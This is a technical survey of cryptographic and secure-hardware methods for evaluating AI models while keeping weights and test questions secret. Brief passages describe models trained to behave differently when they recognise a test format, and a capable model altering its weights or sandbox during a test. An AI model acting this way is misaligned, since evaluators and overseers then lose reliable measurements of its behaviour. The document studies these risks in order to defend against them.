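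Such comparisons work much less well if the provider uses a substitute model for only some of the answers. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) reports a test of one method on conversations in which a substitute model wrote some or all of the replies. After eight replies, the method detected the substitute every time if it had written all of them, 78–79% of the time if each reply had a one-in-two chance of coming from it, and 35–36% if the chance was one in four. The method also raised false alarms in 1–11% of conversations with no substitution. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) warns that audits based only on a model's output are often not robust to realistic substitution. A provider could also train the new model to imitate the old one on the questions it expects from auditors.

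Audits are stronger if the provider cooperates. In *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026), the provider commits to a summary of the model's internal activity for each answer, before it knows which summaries the auditor will ask to see. This adds at most 2.1% to the running time. The provider can still cheat by running the right model for the summary and sending the customer another model's answer. Doing so saves no money, which should discourage a company from substituting a cheaper model, but not a developer that wants to hide how its model behaves. A cryptographic proof for every answer would be much harder to evade, but its overhead is 1,000 to 10,000 times the ordinary computation, according to the same paper.

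### Conan

*Conan* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines a commitment, a proof of accuracy and secure computation in one two-party system. The server owns the model, like the developer in an evaluation, and the client has the data, like the evaluator.

1. The server commits to its weights using tags that the client can check with a private key.
2. The client chooses a test set, and the server gives a *zero-knowledge proof* that the committed model reaches the claimed accuracy on it. The proof convinces the client without revealing the weights.
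3. The client enters further, secret inputs, and the two parties run the committed model on them. The tags ensure that the server uses the same weights as before.

Chen and colleagues note that zero-knowledge proofs of this type require the client's data in plain text, so the server presumably sees the test set in the second step. By then the server can no longer change the model it committed to, but it could train its next model on the questions. An evaluator should therefore use questions it is willing to reveal for the proof and keep the secret ones for the third step.

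Chen and colleagues tested Conan on two small image classifiers, with two and seven layers. The commitment and proof took less than 75 seconds for either network, but this covers only one test image. Over a slow connection, the third step took 11.4 seconds per image for the smaller network and 75.7 seconds for the larger one. At that rate, 1,000 images would take the larger network about 21 hours. On a fast network, this step ran 17 and 67 times as fast as published results for Overdrive, a SPDZ-type protocol that protects against cheating by either party.

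Much of this speed comes from assuming that only the server might cheat, so Conan does not protect the weights against an evaluator who does not follow the protocol. Either party can also still stop the run. Conan has not been tested on language models, though Chen and colleagues expect it to work on them in principle. Operations such as division and exponentiation would each take thousands of single-bit multiplications.

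Spot checks of the answers can't replace protection against a malicious server. In some protocols for semi-honest parties, the server can secretly remove the mask from an intermediate result, finish the calculation in plain text and deliver the correct answer. The client would find nothing wrong with the answer, although the server had learned what the protocol was supposed to hide.

### Hiding test tokens among the questions

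An evaluator who hires outside servers to run a public model can check which model they ran by hiding extra tokens in its secret prompts. In *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) insert three such tokens at random positions in each prompt, and the servers cannot distinguish them from the others. The model processes the extra tokens separately from the rest, and the evaluator compares its raw output at those positions with a list computed in advance. In tests on small Llama and Qwen models, ordinary variation in the hardware's arithmetic changed the output by at most 10.9 on the paper's distance measure, while a single step of further training changed it by at least 471.

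A server can still cheat by skipping some of the work. If it leaves out one token at random from a prompt of 100 tokens plus the three extra ones, it passes the check 97% of the time. Pal and colleagues therefore propose a second version, which also mixes one of 100 possible noise patterns into the other tokens. A small program then identifies the pattern from the model's final output about 99% of the time. That may not be accurate enough. If errors at 100 positions were independent, 63% of honest runs would contain at least one error, and the protocol's strict rule would reject those runs.

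The second version, built on SIGMA, took 22.1 seconds to produce one token with Llama-2-7B, compared with 369.7 seconds for a zero-knowledge system called zkLLM. But zkLLM offers a stronger guarantee, since Pal and colleagues' method relies on statistical evidence and fails if all the servers collude.

The method also assumes that the weights are public and that a trusted party has computed the reference list. It therefore helps an evaluator who rents servers to test an open model, but it does not solve the problem for the developer's secret weights.

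### Auditing a secret test

The developer, by contrast, worries that the test is bad. Some questions may be ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked as correct, and the developer can't inspect them. Rajore and colleagues suggest letting an independent auditor check a random sample. If 5% of the questions are bad, the chance that 100 randomly chosen ones are all good is 0.95¹⁰⁰, about 0.6%. An auditor who finds no fault with 100 questions can be fairly confident that at least 95% of the test is good.

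This works only if the evaluator shows the auditor real test questions. A dishonest evaluator could wait for the auditor to ask for question 17 and then write a good one. To prevent this, the evaluator commits to each question and answer separately before the auditor chooses which to see, then opens only the commitments the auditor asks for.

The evaluator could still show the auditor a good test and enter a bad one into the protocol. Rajore and colleagues solve this by giving the auditor and the developer the same commitments and requiring a zero-knowledge proof that the evaluation used the committed questions. The five institutes could instead check the questions the same way as the weights.

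A sample of 100 may be too small if the score is close to a pass mark. Suppose the pass mark is 80% and a model would get 81% on a fair test of 1,000 questions. If the evaluator marked a wrong answer as correct on 20 questions, without knowing which ones the model gets right, the score would fall to about 79.4%. The auditor would miss all 20 about 13% of the time. If only ten questions were bad, the auditor would have to read about 400 to have a 99.4% chance of catching at least one. The evaluator can write extra questions and remove the ones the auditor has seen, but good questions are expensive to write.

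The institutes can also run some audits inside the protocol and reveal only whether the test set passed. For example, they could count duplicate questions or check that the correct answers are spread evenly over A to D. They can't use these audits to judge whether a chemistry question is sensible.

### Why both sides should stay in the dark

A test can be unfair even if every question in it is correct. For example, an evaluator who knows that a model is weak at organic chemistry could ask about little else. Buchsbaum and colleagues propose mutual secrecy to prevent this and to stop the developer from fitting its model to the test.

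Writing a new test for every model would also prevent such fitting, but it is expensive. Another option is to test everyone on the same day, as US colleges do with the SAT admissions exam, but each new date needs a new test. A secret test can be reused, although every published score reveals a little about it. To show that secure evaluation is feasible, Buchsbaum and colleagues used three servers to apply a lender's model to a customer's financial data, where one of the servers could be malicious. The model consisted of 32 small decision trees, and the run took 15.4 seconds.

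Secrecy during the run is not enough if one side already knows something about the other's input. If the model is already sold through an API, the evaluator can try draft questions on it and keep the ones the model gets wrong. The evaluator should therefore commit to the test before getting access to the model.

The developer may know the format of the test without knowing the questions. Buchsbaum and colleagues cite reports that Fiat designed diesel engines whose emission controls switched off after 22 minutes, while the German emissions test lasts 20 minutes. A developer could similarly train a model to be careful whenever it sees a multiple-choice question. Hiding the questions would not prevent this, because the parties have to agree on the format before they can write the program.

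Buchsbaum and colleagues concede that an evaluator can still submit a very hard test, as long as it isn't aimed at a particular model. They leave open how to reward "truthful" tests or measure whether a test is truthful. Running the committed questions on several public models would be a partial check that doesn't require secret weights. If models that do well on similar tests do badly on this one, the test is suspect. But this check would not reveal questions aimed at a weakness that only the developer's model has.

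### Failures that remain possible

Even if every commitment is valid, the developer may have trained the model on questions similar to those in the test set. The committed weights include whatever the model has memorised. If the developer committed to the weights before the evaluator wrote the questions, it can't have trained the model on those exact questions, but it may have used near copies from textbooks or older tests.

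The developer can also replace the model after the test. The commitment and the score remain valid, but they apply to a model that is no longer in use. The table lists signs of this and other failures.

| Failure | Sign |
|---|---|
| The developer enters different weights | The shares don't match the commitment |
| The developer never sold the committed model | The public service's answers differ from the committed model's from the first day |
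| The developer replaces the model after the test | The answers match at first and differ from some later date |
| The service sends only some requests to another model | Small differences that become clear only over many answers |
| The test contains wrong answers | The auditor finds errors, or several strong models agree on an answer that the test marks as wrong |
| The evaluator shows the auditor a different test | The questions in the protocol don't match the commitments |
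| The evaluator chose questions that this model gets wrong | The model does much worse than on an independent test of the same subject, while other models do not |
| The developer trained on similar questions | The score falls on new questions of equal difficulty |
| The model recognises the format of the test | The model behaves differently when the same questions appear in ordinary conversation |

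Only the two mismatches with a commitment are close to proof of cheating, and even those could result from a mistake such as uploading an old file. The other signs can have innocent explanations, such as an update that fixes a security flaw and also changes the model's answers. The contract could therefore require the developer to publish a new commitment with every update, and specify which changes require a new test. An auditor who finds that the answers have changed can then ask for the matching commitment. If the developer has none, it has broken the contract, whatever its reason for the change.

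## Releasing the score without leaks or suppression

When the institutes finish the computation, they hold the score as shares and still have to open it to someone. A party who dislikes the score may try to stop the others from seeing it, and anyone who receives it may be able to work out more from it than the owners intended.

### Restarting until the model passes

Suppose the developer and the evaluator run the protocol by themselves, and the developer learns the score first. The pass mark is 80%, and the model gets 79%. The developer stops the protocol before the evaluator learns the score, says its server crashed and asks for another run. The evaluator can't tell this from a real crash.

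A second run could give a different score if the model chooses its answers partly at random, or if each run draws new questions from a larger pool. If each run draws 1,000 questions at random from a much larger pool and the pass mark is 80%, a model that would get 79.3% of the pool right has about a 30% chance of passing each time. The chance that it fails four times in a row is 0.7⁴, or about 24%, so a developer who can restart three times without penalty has about a 76% chance of passing. With nine restarts, the chance is about 97%.

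The parties can remove this advantage by fixing the randomness in advance. After committing to the weights and the questions, the developer and the evaluator each commit to a secret random number. The protocol adds the two numbers and uses the total, called the *seed*, to make every random choice. Neither party knows the seed, and it is random as long as at least one of them chose its number at random. A rerun has to use the same commitments, so it gives the same score. If each party truncates its own shares, though, rounding may differ slightly between runs, which could occasionally change a very close answer. The developer can still hide a bad score by stopping the protocol.

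### Choosing who sees the score first

In the running example, the five institutes send their shares of the score to both owners at once. The developer could learn the score early and have it withheld only if three of the institutes colluded with it.

Two owners working alone cannot rely on an honest majority, and Cleve's theorem rules out a general fair protocol for them. They could instead send the score only to the evaluator, so that the developer would not know the result if it stopped the run. The contract should then require the evaluator to publish the score.

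With three or more parties and no honest majority, even a single output party can't always be guaranteed a result. Alon, Saldman and Omri (2025) trace the systematic study of this problem to Halevi and colleagues, who proved in 2019 that such a guarantee is possible for some functions and impossible for others. The obstacle is an attack called double dipping, which lets a cheater guess twice, as in the three-party matching game described earlier. If the regulator is the only output party and secretly colludes with the evaluator, the evaluator can stop responding once the two have learned something about the score. The developer and the regulator then have to finish without the evaluator, perhaps using a default test, and the regulator learns about the model's results on two tests. For some functions, including the matching game, no protocol can prevent this, however many rounds it takes.

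An evaluation can avoid this result, at least in theory. Halevi and colleagues found that a guaranteed output is possible if one of two input parties can enter an input that makes the other's irrelevant. The special value for "no model submitted" is such an input, since it produces the same output for every test. The regulator could therefore count on receiving either a score or a message that no model was submitted.

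### Hiding the moment when the score appears

If both owners are due the score, letting the evaluator see it first prevents the developer from suppressing it but allows the evaluator to do so. One older solution is *gradual release*, in which the parties unlock the score little by little, so that if one stops, both need about the same amount of computing to finish. Gordon and Katz (2010), in *Partial Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation*, object that the protocol doesn't specify when an honest party should start this computation, and that a cheater may have far more computing power. An AI developer probably has far more than an evaluator. If its computers are 1,000 times as fast, a score that it can unlock in an hour will take the evaluator about six weeks.

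Gordon and Katz propose *partial fairness*, which limits a cheater's chance of success to about 1 in p, for a p that the parties choose. As in the completely fair protocols described earlier, the parties exchange shares of one result per round, and the results change from decoys to the true score in a secret round. Here some of the decoys are random scores, so a cheater can't be sure when the true score has appeared.

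With partial fairness, the number of rounds can be roughly p² times the number of possible outputs. It doesn't have to depend on the number of possible inputs, which is far too large when the inputs are model weights.

| Output | Possible values | Rounds if p = 10 | Rounds if p = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 2 | 200 | 20,000 |
| Whole percentage | 101 | 10,100 | 1.01 million |
| Correct answers out of 1,000 | 1,001 | 100,100 | 10.01 million |

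Preparing the decoys is harder than exchanging shares 200 times, because most decoys are real computations, such as the score of the developer's model on a random test or of a random model on the evaluator's test. A straightforward version with 200 rounds would need about 400 extra evaluations. Each would take 3.4 hours by the earlier estimate for 1,000 questions and a model like Llama2-7B, so together they would take about eight weeks.

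If the developer stops early, an honest evaluator may also end up with a decoy and be unable to tell it from the true score. Gordon and Katz prove that, for some yes-or-no functions with very large inputs, no protocol can both reduce the cheater's chance below one in four and ensure that honest parties never accept a wrong result. Beimel, Lindell and colleagues study partial fairness for larger groups in *1/p-Secure Multiparty Computation without Honest Majority and the Best of Both Worlds*.

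Another approach is to make the parties decide whether to abort before anyone can know the score. *CRAFT*, by Baum, David and colleagues, does this with *time-lock puzzles*, which take a long series of steps to solve and can't be solved faster with more computers. Suppose the parties lock the score in a puzzle that takes at least an hour to solve, and have ten minutes to confirm that they have received the puzzle. Anyone who stops within the ten minutes does so without knowing the score, and after that everyone can solve the puzzle. But the parties have to estimate the speed of the fastest single processor a cheater might own.

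### Making an abort expensive

Parties who can't prevent an abort can agree on a penalty for it. In *Secure Multiparty Computations on Bitcoin* (2013), Andrychowicz, Dziembowski and colleagues used Bitcoin to build a commitment in which a party that does not reveal its secret by a deadline pays a fine. They ran the transactions for a lottery on the real Bitcoin network. In *Fair Two-Party Computations via Bitcoin Deposits* (2013), they extended the idea to any two-party computation, though this required a small change to Bitcoin.

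*How to Use Bitcoin to Design Fair Protocols* (Bentov and Kumaresan, 2017) shows how to build such penalties from a contract called *claim-or-refund*. One party deposits money, and the other can claim it by publishing a specified secret before a deadline. Otherwise the money goes back to the depositor. Suppose the developer and the evaluator each hold one share of the score and have committed to it, and both shares are needed to read the score.

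1. The evaluator deposits €10 million, which the developer can claim by publishing both shares by Friday.
2. The developer deposits €10 million, which the evaluator can claim by publishing its own share by Thursday.
3. The evaluator publishes its share and collects the developer's money.
4. The developer can now read the score. If it publishes its share as well, it collects the evaluator's deposit and both are even. If it keeps quiet, it has lost €10 million to the evaluator.

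If either party backs out before the third step, nobody learns the score and all deposits are refunded. The scheme also works for larger groups, with a fixed number of these contracts per party. Bentov and Kumaresan say it could easily be adapted to use PayPal or a trusted bank instead of Bitcoin.

The honest party is guaranteed the money but not the score. This may satisfy a business partner, but it is much less useful to a public that wants to know whether a model is dangerous. The penalty also has to be large enough to deter cheating. Suppose that a pass is worth €100 million to the developer and that each new run has a 30% chance of success. Another attempt is then worth at least €30 million, so a developer that has just seen a failing score would forfeit €10 million to get one. If a fixed seed makes every rerun give the same result, the deposit only has to exceed the value of hiding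 the fail. However, a large deposit heavily penalizes an honest developer that loses power between the third and fourth steps.

Bentov and Kumaresan also discuss *optimistic* protocols, in which the parties pay a trusted server to restore fairness if someone cheats, so that the honest party gets the actual score. But the server must not collude with the cheater, and Bentov and Kumaresan object that the honest party must make an extra effort while the cheater essentially goes unpunished.

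### Rules for unfinished runs

The simplest rule is to count every aborted run as a fail. The developer then gains nothing by stopping the run, but anyone else who can stop it can make a good model fail. A competitor might bribe an institute to stop the run, or an institute might have a power cut. With the invented outage rates used earlier, outages would fail 23% of honest developers if any one institute could block the run, compared with 0.12% if blocking took three institutes.

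The penalty should therefore apply only to a party that the protocol has identified as the cause of the abort. The contract could include rules like these.

| What happened | Entry in the record | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| An owner withdraws before the run starts | Withdrawn, with the owner's name | No score |
| The developer stops the run | Stopped by the developer | Counts as a fail |
| The evaluator stops the run | Stopped by the evaluator | The evaluator pays for a rerun with the same inputs and seed |
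| An institute stops the run | Stopped by that institute | The others finish, or repeat the run with the same inputs and seed |
| Nobody can tell who stopped it | Unexplained | One repeat with the same inputs and seed, then an entry of "no result" |

Corrupt parties can choose which of them takes the blame, so a developer might persuade a friendly institute to crash the run for it. The developer would then avoid the automatic fail, but the rerun would give the same score. To keep blocking the score, the developer would need a new accomplice each time, and every attempt would appear in the record.

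The register is useful only if it lists every run that started, including those that never produced a score. Before each run, the institutes can publish a run number, the date and the commitments to the weights, questions and seed, then add the outcome afterwards. Readers who see one pass and three unexplained stops will know to be careful. The institutes should refuse to compute anything that isn't in the register and should share the register with other evaluators. Otherwise the developer could take the same model to four groups and publicise the best result.

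*Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) proposes something similar, in which participants commit to results on a blockchain before revealing them, so that outsiders can check the scores that AI companies report. A blockchain makes it hard to delete an entry but can't force anyone to create one. The paper's pilot study found that language models acting as judges changed their scores on some tasks when they were no longer blind. This supports keeping graders blind but provides little evidence about whether a register would prevent suppression.

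### What a score can reveal

A secure protocol hides everything except the output, so the owners have to decide how much the output may reveal. For example, if a simple model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ with secret weights w₁ and w₂, an evaluator who enters (1, 0) and (0, 1) and sees the exact outputs learns both weights.

A language model is far more complicated, and the letters it chooses reveal much less than exact numbers would. Each choice among four letters carries at most two bits of information, so 1,000 choices carry at most 2,000 bits. A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights contains 112 billion bits. The evaluator can't reconstruct the weights from the letters, but it could learn something specific, such as whether the model has memorised a particular document. Individual results can also hurt the evaluator by showing the developer which parts of the test to train its model for.

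Publishing only the total is safer, but two totals can reveal an individual result.

| Run | Questions | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 to 1,000 | 812 |
| Second | 1 to 999 | 811 |

The model must have got question 1,000 right. Even if the first run had shown only that the model disagreed with the answer marked correct, the evaluator could find the letter it chose in at most three attempts by changing the marked answer and rerunning the test. A fixed seed makes the subtraction exact, because the model answers the other 999 questions the same way each time.

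A dishonest evaluator can even extract individual results from a single total by entering one question once, a second twice and a third four times. If these seven entries earn five points, the model got the first and third questions right and the second wrong, because only 1 + 4 makes 5. Doing this with nine questions would take 511 entries. The institutes can check for exact duplicates inside the protocol, but they would probably miss paraphrases.

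The developer can use a similar trick to learn about the test. It could submit a model that answers B when a question mentions a certain chemical and gives no answer otherwise. The score would then show how many questions mention the chemical and have B as the correct answer. This model would be very different from the one on sale, so comparing the two should expose the trick, but only after the score has been released.

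### Limiting what each score reveals

The institutes can limit the number of runs for each model and test. They can also use the commitments to individual questions to count how many questions two tests share, and refuse a test that is almost the same as an earlier one. A total out of 1,000 has 1,001 possible values, so it reveals just under ten bits. Ten runs reveal fewer than 100 bits, whatever inputs the parties choose.

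A pass-or-fail result reveals only one bit, but that bit can still give away an individual answer. Suppose the pass mark is 800 and the evaluator has padded the test with easy questions until the model scores exactly 800. If the evaluator then replaces one question with an impossible one, the result changes to a fail only if the model had answered the original question correctly. Rounded scores have the same weakness near a rounding threshold. Coarse results are also less useful to readers, who can't tell a model that narrowly failed from one that failed badly.

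Adding noise removes these sharp edges. *Differential privacy* is the standard way to measure how much protection the noise provides. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] + δ.

When δ is 0, adding or removing one record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. A positive δ allows a small chance that this limit fails. In an evaluation, a record could be one question and the model's result on it.

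One question changes the total by at most 1, so the institutes can reach a given ε, with δ = 0, by adding random noise with an average size of 1/ε. For ε = 0.1, the average size is ten correct answers, or one percentage point on a test of 1,000 questions. An evaluator that tries the subtraction above, starting with a 50% guess about question 1,000, can then become at most 52.5% confident.

Each repeated run weakens this protection because the values of ε add up. Ten scores with ε = 0.1 each have a combined ε of 1. If the institutes drew fresh noise each time they repeated the same test, anyone could remove most of the noise by averaging the results, so it should come from the fixed seed. No party may know the noise in advance, since that party could then subtract it from the score. Noise also makes narrow passes less reliable. If the institutes use the standard (Laplace) distribution with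 ε = 0.1, a model with 790 correct answers has an 18% chance of reaching a pass mark of 800.

Noise of this size hides the result on a single question, but not the model's general ability, which the score is supposed to measure. It also doesn't hide a fact that affects hundreds of questions. For a single run on a committed test that nobody will use again, the owners may reasonably decide to publish the exact total. Noise is more useful for a test that many developers take over several years.

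### Protecting the training data

A score or an answer can also leak information about the people whose data the developer trained on. *SPRINT* (Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann, 2026) combines MPC with differential privacy to prevent this. The model's owner starts from RoBERTa, a public language model with 125 million parameters, and adapts it to private data, adding noise during training so that no single record can have much influence on the weights. Two servers then run the adapted model on shares. The servers must be semi-honest and not collude, and a trusted dealer supplies the preprocessing material.

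Adding noise to the weights instead of the score lets the owner answer any number of questions without using up more of the privacy budget, because anything computed from the protected weights has the same protection. But this protects only the private training data, not the test questions or the model's score.

Capano and colleagues tested the system on four language tasks with ε = 8. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the system and for an earlier method that also trains with noise.

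| Task | Earlier method, ordinary computation | SPRINT, ordinary computation | SPRINT, with MPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (is a film review positive?) | 92.2 | 92.2 | 91.4 |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 83.5 | 78.6 | 78.2 |
| QNLI (does a passage answer a question?) | 87.3 | 85.2 | 85.0 |
| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 85.7 | 82.7 | 82.6 |

Secure computation lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point on every task. The gap between the two training methods is larger, averaging 2.5 points and reaching 4.9 on MNLI. Capano and colleagues suspect the gap arises because they trained for only ten passes through the data. Both methods add noise, so the comparison doesn't show how much the noise lowers accuracy.

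SPRINT is also fairly fast because about 99% of the parameters are public and only the small adapted part has to stay secret. With graphics processors, a fast local network and batches of 32, it takes 12.3 seconds per input, or about 3.4 hours for 1,000 inputs. A developer that trained its whole model in secret would not get this speedup.

The privacy guarantee is weaker than it may sound. In the worst case, with ε = 8, one person's record could make an outcome almost 3,000 times as likely, although the actual effect is probably much smaller. Capano and colleagues also tried many training settings on the private data and, like earlier researchers, did not count those trials towards the privacy budget.

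## Running the evaluation in secure hardware instead

A *secure enclave* is a protected environment inside a processor that encrypts everything it holds in memory, so the machine's owner can't read it. It replaces the trusted person more directly than a protocol does. The developer sends in the weights, the evaluator sends in the questions, and ordinary software computes the score without shares, triples or masks. The model runs at close to its normal speed, but the developer and evaluator both have to trust the hardware.

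### How an enclave proves what it is running

Trask and colleagues explain that the protection starts with secret numbers the manufacturer burns into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature comes from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip also creates a temporary key to encrypt the enclave's memory, and it destroys that key when the enclave stops.

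An evaluator who encrypts the questions still needs to know which program will receive them, since that program might forward them to the developer. The chip therefore provides an *attestation*, a signed statement identifying the software it has loaded.

1. As the machine starts, each layer of software takes a fingerprint of the next layer before handing over control. Changing any layer changes the list of fingerprints.
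2. The enclave creates a key pair for receiving secrets and adds the public key to the list.
3. The evaluator sends a fresh random number, which the chip includes in the signed report. Nobody can then pass off an old report as a new one.
4. The evaluator checks the signature and the random number, and compares the fingerprints with those of the software it expects. If they match, it sends the questions through a channel that only this enclave can decrypt. The developer does the same with the weights.

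A fingerprint is useful only if the evaluator knows which program it belongs to. The software should be open source, and anyone who builds it from the source should get exactly the same file. An evaluator can then leave the rebuilding to others, because one honest person who rebuilds it and publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution. The lowest layers of software, which Intel or AMD supplies with the processor, are closed source, so the owners have to trust the manufacturer's code there.

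The approved program must also be secure. If it allowed remote logins, an administrator could change the code after the attestation, and the fingerprints sent earlier would still match the approved version. Enclave software therefore omits support for screens, keyboards and remote login. It also restricts outgoing messages.

This weakness casts doubt on one of Trask and colleagues' more speculative ideas. They suggest that the run would halt if a very capable model tried to alter its weights or sandbox during a test, because the enclave's fingerprint would no longer match. But a fingerprint taken at loading doesn't reflect later changes in memory, so the enclave would need further checks while the model runs.

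Enclaves make it much easier to tie a score to a particular model. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the enclave computes fingerprints of the weights, the test code and the questions, signs a statement linking them to the score, and publishes it in a public log. Hash functions, which are very slow to compute on shares, run at full speed in an enclave. The developer can also serve its customers from an enclave, which sends with every answer a signed statement that the answer came from the model with that score. An auditor would then not need statistical comparisons, but the developer would have to run its whole public service in enclaves.

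### Approving code that contains secrets

Two millionaires who use an enclave to compare their fortunes can both read the short program before they enter anything. But in an AI evaluation, the developer's code for running the model and the evaluator's code for analysing the answers may both contain trade secrets, so each side may have to approve a program it can't fully read.

Trask and colleagues' solution builds on the fact that every program is made of smaller functions, the most basic of which, such as adding two lists of numbers, contain no secrets. The developer can hide parts of its code if the enclave confirms that those parts call only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out. This suits code written entirely with public libraries such as PyTorch.

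The list restricts how data can leave the enclave, but not what the permitted output contains. An evaluator's hidden code could encode some of the weights in what looks like a table of scores. The developer should therefore insist on a small output in a fixed format.

### From five rows of data to a commercial model

The nonprofit OpenMined, which develops the program PySyft for this kind of collaboration, tried the procedure in 2024 with the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) and the AI company Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial, which used GPT-2, an old public language model, in place of Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a biology dataset, in place of the institute's secret questions. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud, with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor (GPU).

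A researcher wrote the test code using mock versions of the model and the data. Both organisations approved the code, and the enclave ran it, sent the researcher the result and shut down. With everyone on one call, this took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the files, computing and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the other 96% of the time agreeing on what to run. Neither side had put a real secret at risk, so the trial tested the procedure but not whether the organisations would trust it.

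Isaac and colleagues announced on 27 August 2026 that Google DeepMind had taken that further step. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller commercial models. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, two organisations evaluated it in turn, and Google DeepMind could not see their prompts or the model's responses.

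The first was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts had been held in reserve, so no model had processed them, and they covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. The second was Singapore's AI Safety Institute (Singapore AISI), which used its own private prompts to try to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

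The 2026 paper by Trask and colleagues sets out the procedure in seven steps.

1. The developer and the evaluator agree to work together, and each gathers its code and its secret material.
2. One of them launches the enclave and pays for it.
3. Both ask the enclave for its signed fingerprints and check them.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions for testing.
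5. Each uploads its secrets and its code, with any trade secrets blacked out.
6. Each reviews the other's code and tells the enclave that it approves.
7. Once the enclave has both approvals, it runs the code and sends the result to one or both of them, as they have agreed.

In the first evaluation, AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the responses and had its staff grade them. The model could therefore write full answers for people to judge. This is hardly practical with MPC, because a single long answer can take hours.

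The evaluation ran on one Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor that encrypts main memory (a feature called TDX) and one H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. Trask and colleagues put the enclave's overhead at less than 5%, but they took this figure from a 2023 NVIDIA article and did not measure it in the pilot. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, give 5–7% for ordinary use, although one of the tests they report showed 11%. Their company sells enclave services, so it has an interest in low figures. Even at 11%, a ten-hour test would take about an hour longer.

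Trask and colleagues report no scores, so readers can't tell from the evaluations how safe the model is or whether running it in an enclave changes its answers. The evaluations do show that a large developer and two outside evaluators were willing to entrust real secrets to an enclave. Trask and colleagues think legal agreements and code review are now a bigger obstacle than computing overhead, which fits the timings from 2024.

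### What the evaluators had to take on trust

The pilot fell short of the full design in three ways, all of which Trask and colleagues acknowledge. Probably the most serious is that Gemini's software contains proprietary parts that would have taken too much engineering to replace. Neither inspection nor the list of permitted functions could cover all the code that handled the prompts. AVERI knew and accepted this.

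The second is that nobody outside Google can produce an identical copy of the operating system, because each build uses private signing keys. However, the source code is public, Google publishes the expected fingerprints, and outsiders have validated the build process. The third is that Google's own services sign and verify the attestation report.

Google therefore owned the model, ran the cloud, wrote code that outsiders couldn't fully inspect and verified the report. An enclave normally protects its users unless the cloud company and the chip maker collude, and the usual assumption is that neither has much reason to. Here, the cloud company was Google, which was not supposed to see the prompts. An independent host and an independent verifier would have made the evaluation more convincing.

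The choice of host also determines which secret is at greater risk. If the developer hosts the enclave, the weights never leave its premises, but it could exploit a flaw in the enclave to read the questions. If the evaluator hosts it, the evaluator could exploit a flaw to get the weights. A neutral host might exploit a flaw to get both. Developers will presumably prefer to host the enclave themselves, and an evaluator may reasonably accept this if its test is easy enough to replace.

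### What physical access changes

SecurityWeek reports that in 2025, researchers with physical access broke the latest enclave technology from both Intel and AMD. They also broke the attestation of NVIDIA's GPUs, which relies on that technology. These attacks contradict Trask and colleagues' claim that a cloud company couldn't recover the data even by physically inspecting the memory.

SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* describes a 2026 attack that requires control of the server's software and brief physical access. The attack gave the researchers full control of protected machines that use Intel TDX, the technology in the Gemini pilot, and let them forge attestations. The effect on AMD's technology was more limited. The researchers say a simple software patch can't fix the problem.

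Intel and AMD replied that they don't claim their products protect against physical attacks, and Intel (2025) had responded the same way to earlier findings. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that enclaves are supposed to address exactly this threat. He seems to be right about evaluations, because the host controls both the building and the server's software. A large cloud company would risk its business by attacking its customers, so the greater danger may come from a small host, a bribed technician or a government that can compel the host to cooperate.

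Some flaws can be exploited without physical access. *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* (Tom's Hardware) describes one, disclosed in 2026, that let a malicious cloud host read protected memory on AMD processors and forge attestations. AMD has released firmware updates. The attestation report includes the firmware version, so the owners can refuse to send secrets to a machine that lacks the latest fix.

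Even a genuine attestation doesn't show that the secrets will go to the right machine. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker can divert a connection to a compromised machine after the client has verified a legitimate one. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), they tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. Owners therefore need another way to confirm which machine they are connected to and who has access to it.

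### Who can stop the run

The code runs only with both approvals, so either owner can block the evaluation by refusing. Once both have approved, the party that launched the enclave can still stop the evaluation by switching the enclave off, which is its only special privilege. The cloud company can also cut the power, and whoever operates the attestation service can stop a run from starting by refusing to verify the report. Schnabl and colleagues' analysis explicitly excludes attacks that only stop the system.

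If the enclave works as intended, the host can't see the score while the computation is running, so it can't stop the run in response to a bad score. But the host also carries the enclave's messages, so a developer that hosts the enclave and is due a copy of the score could read its own copy and block the evaluator's. The enclave should therefore send the score only to the evaluator, who must then publish it under the contract.

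A host also can't secretly repeat a run until the model passes. When the enclave stops, the chip destroys the key to the enclave's memory, and both owners have to send their secrets and approve the code again. The evaluator can therefore count the restarts and record them in the public register.

### Running copies with several hosts

The owners can make the evaluation harder to stop by running a copy of the enclave with each of several hosts. Any copy that finishes can deliver the score, so someone who wants to block it has to stop every copy. But each copy contains all the weights and questions, so a breach of any one reveals them all. With five copies, the blocking group has five hosts and the reading group has one, for a total of six, the most the earlier inequality allows.

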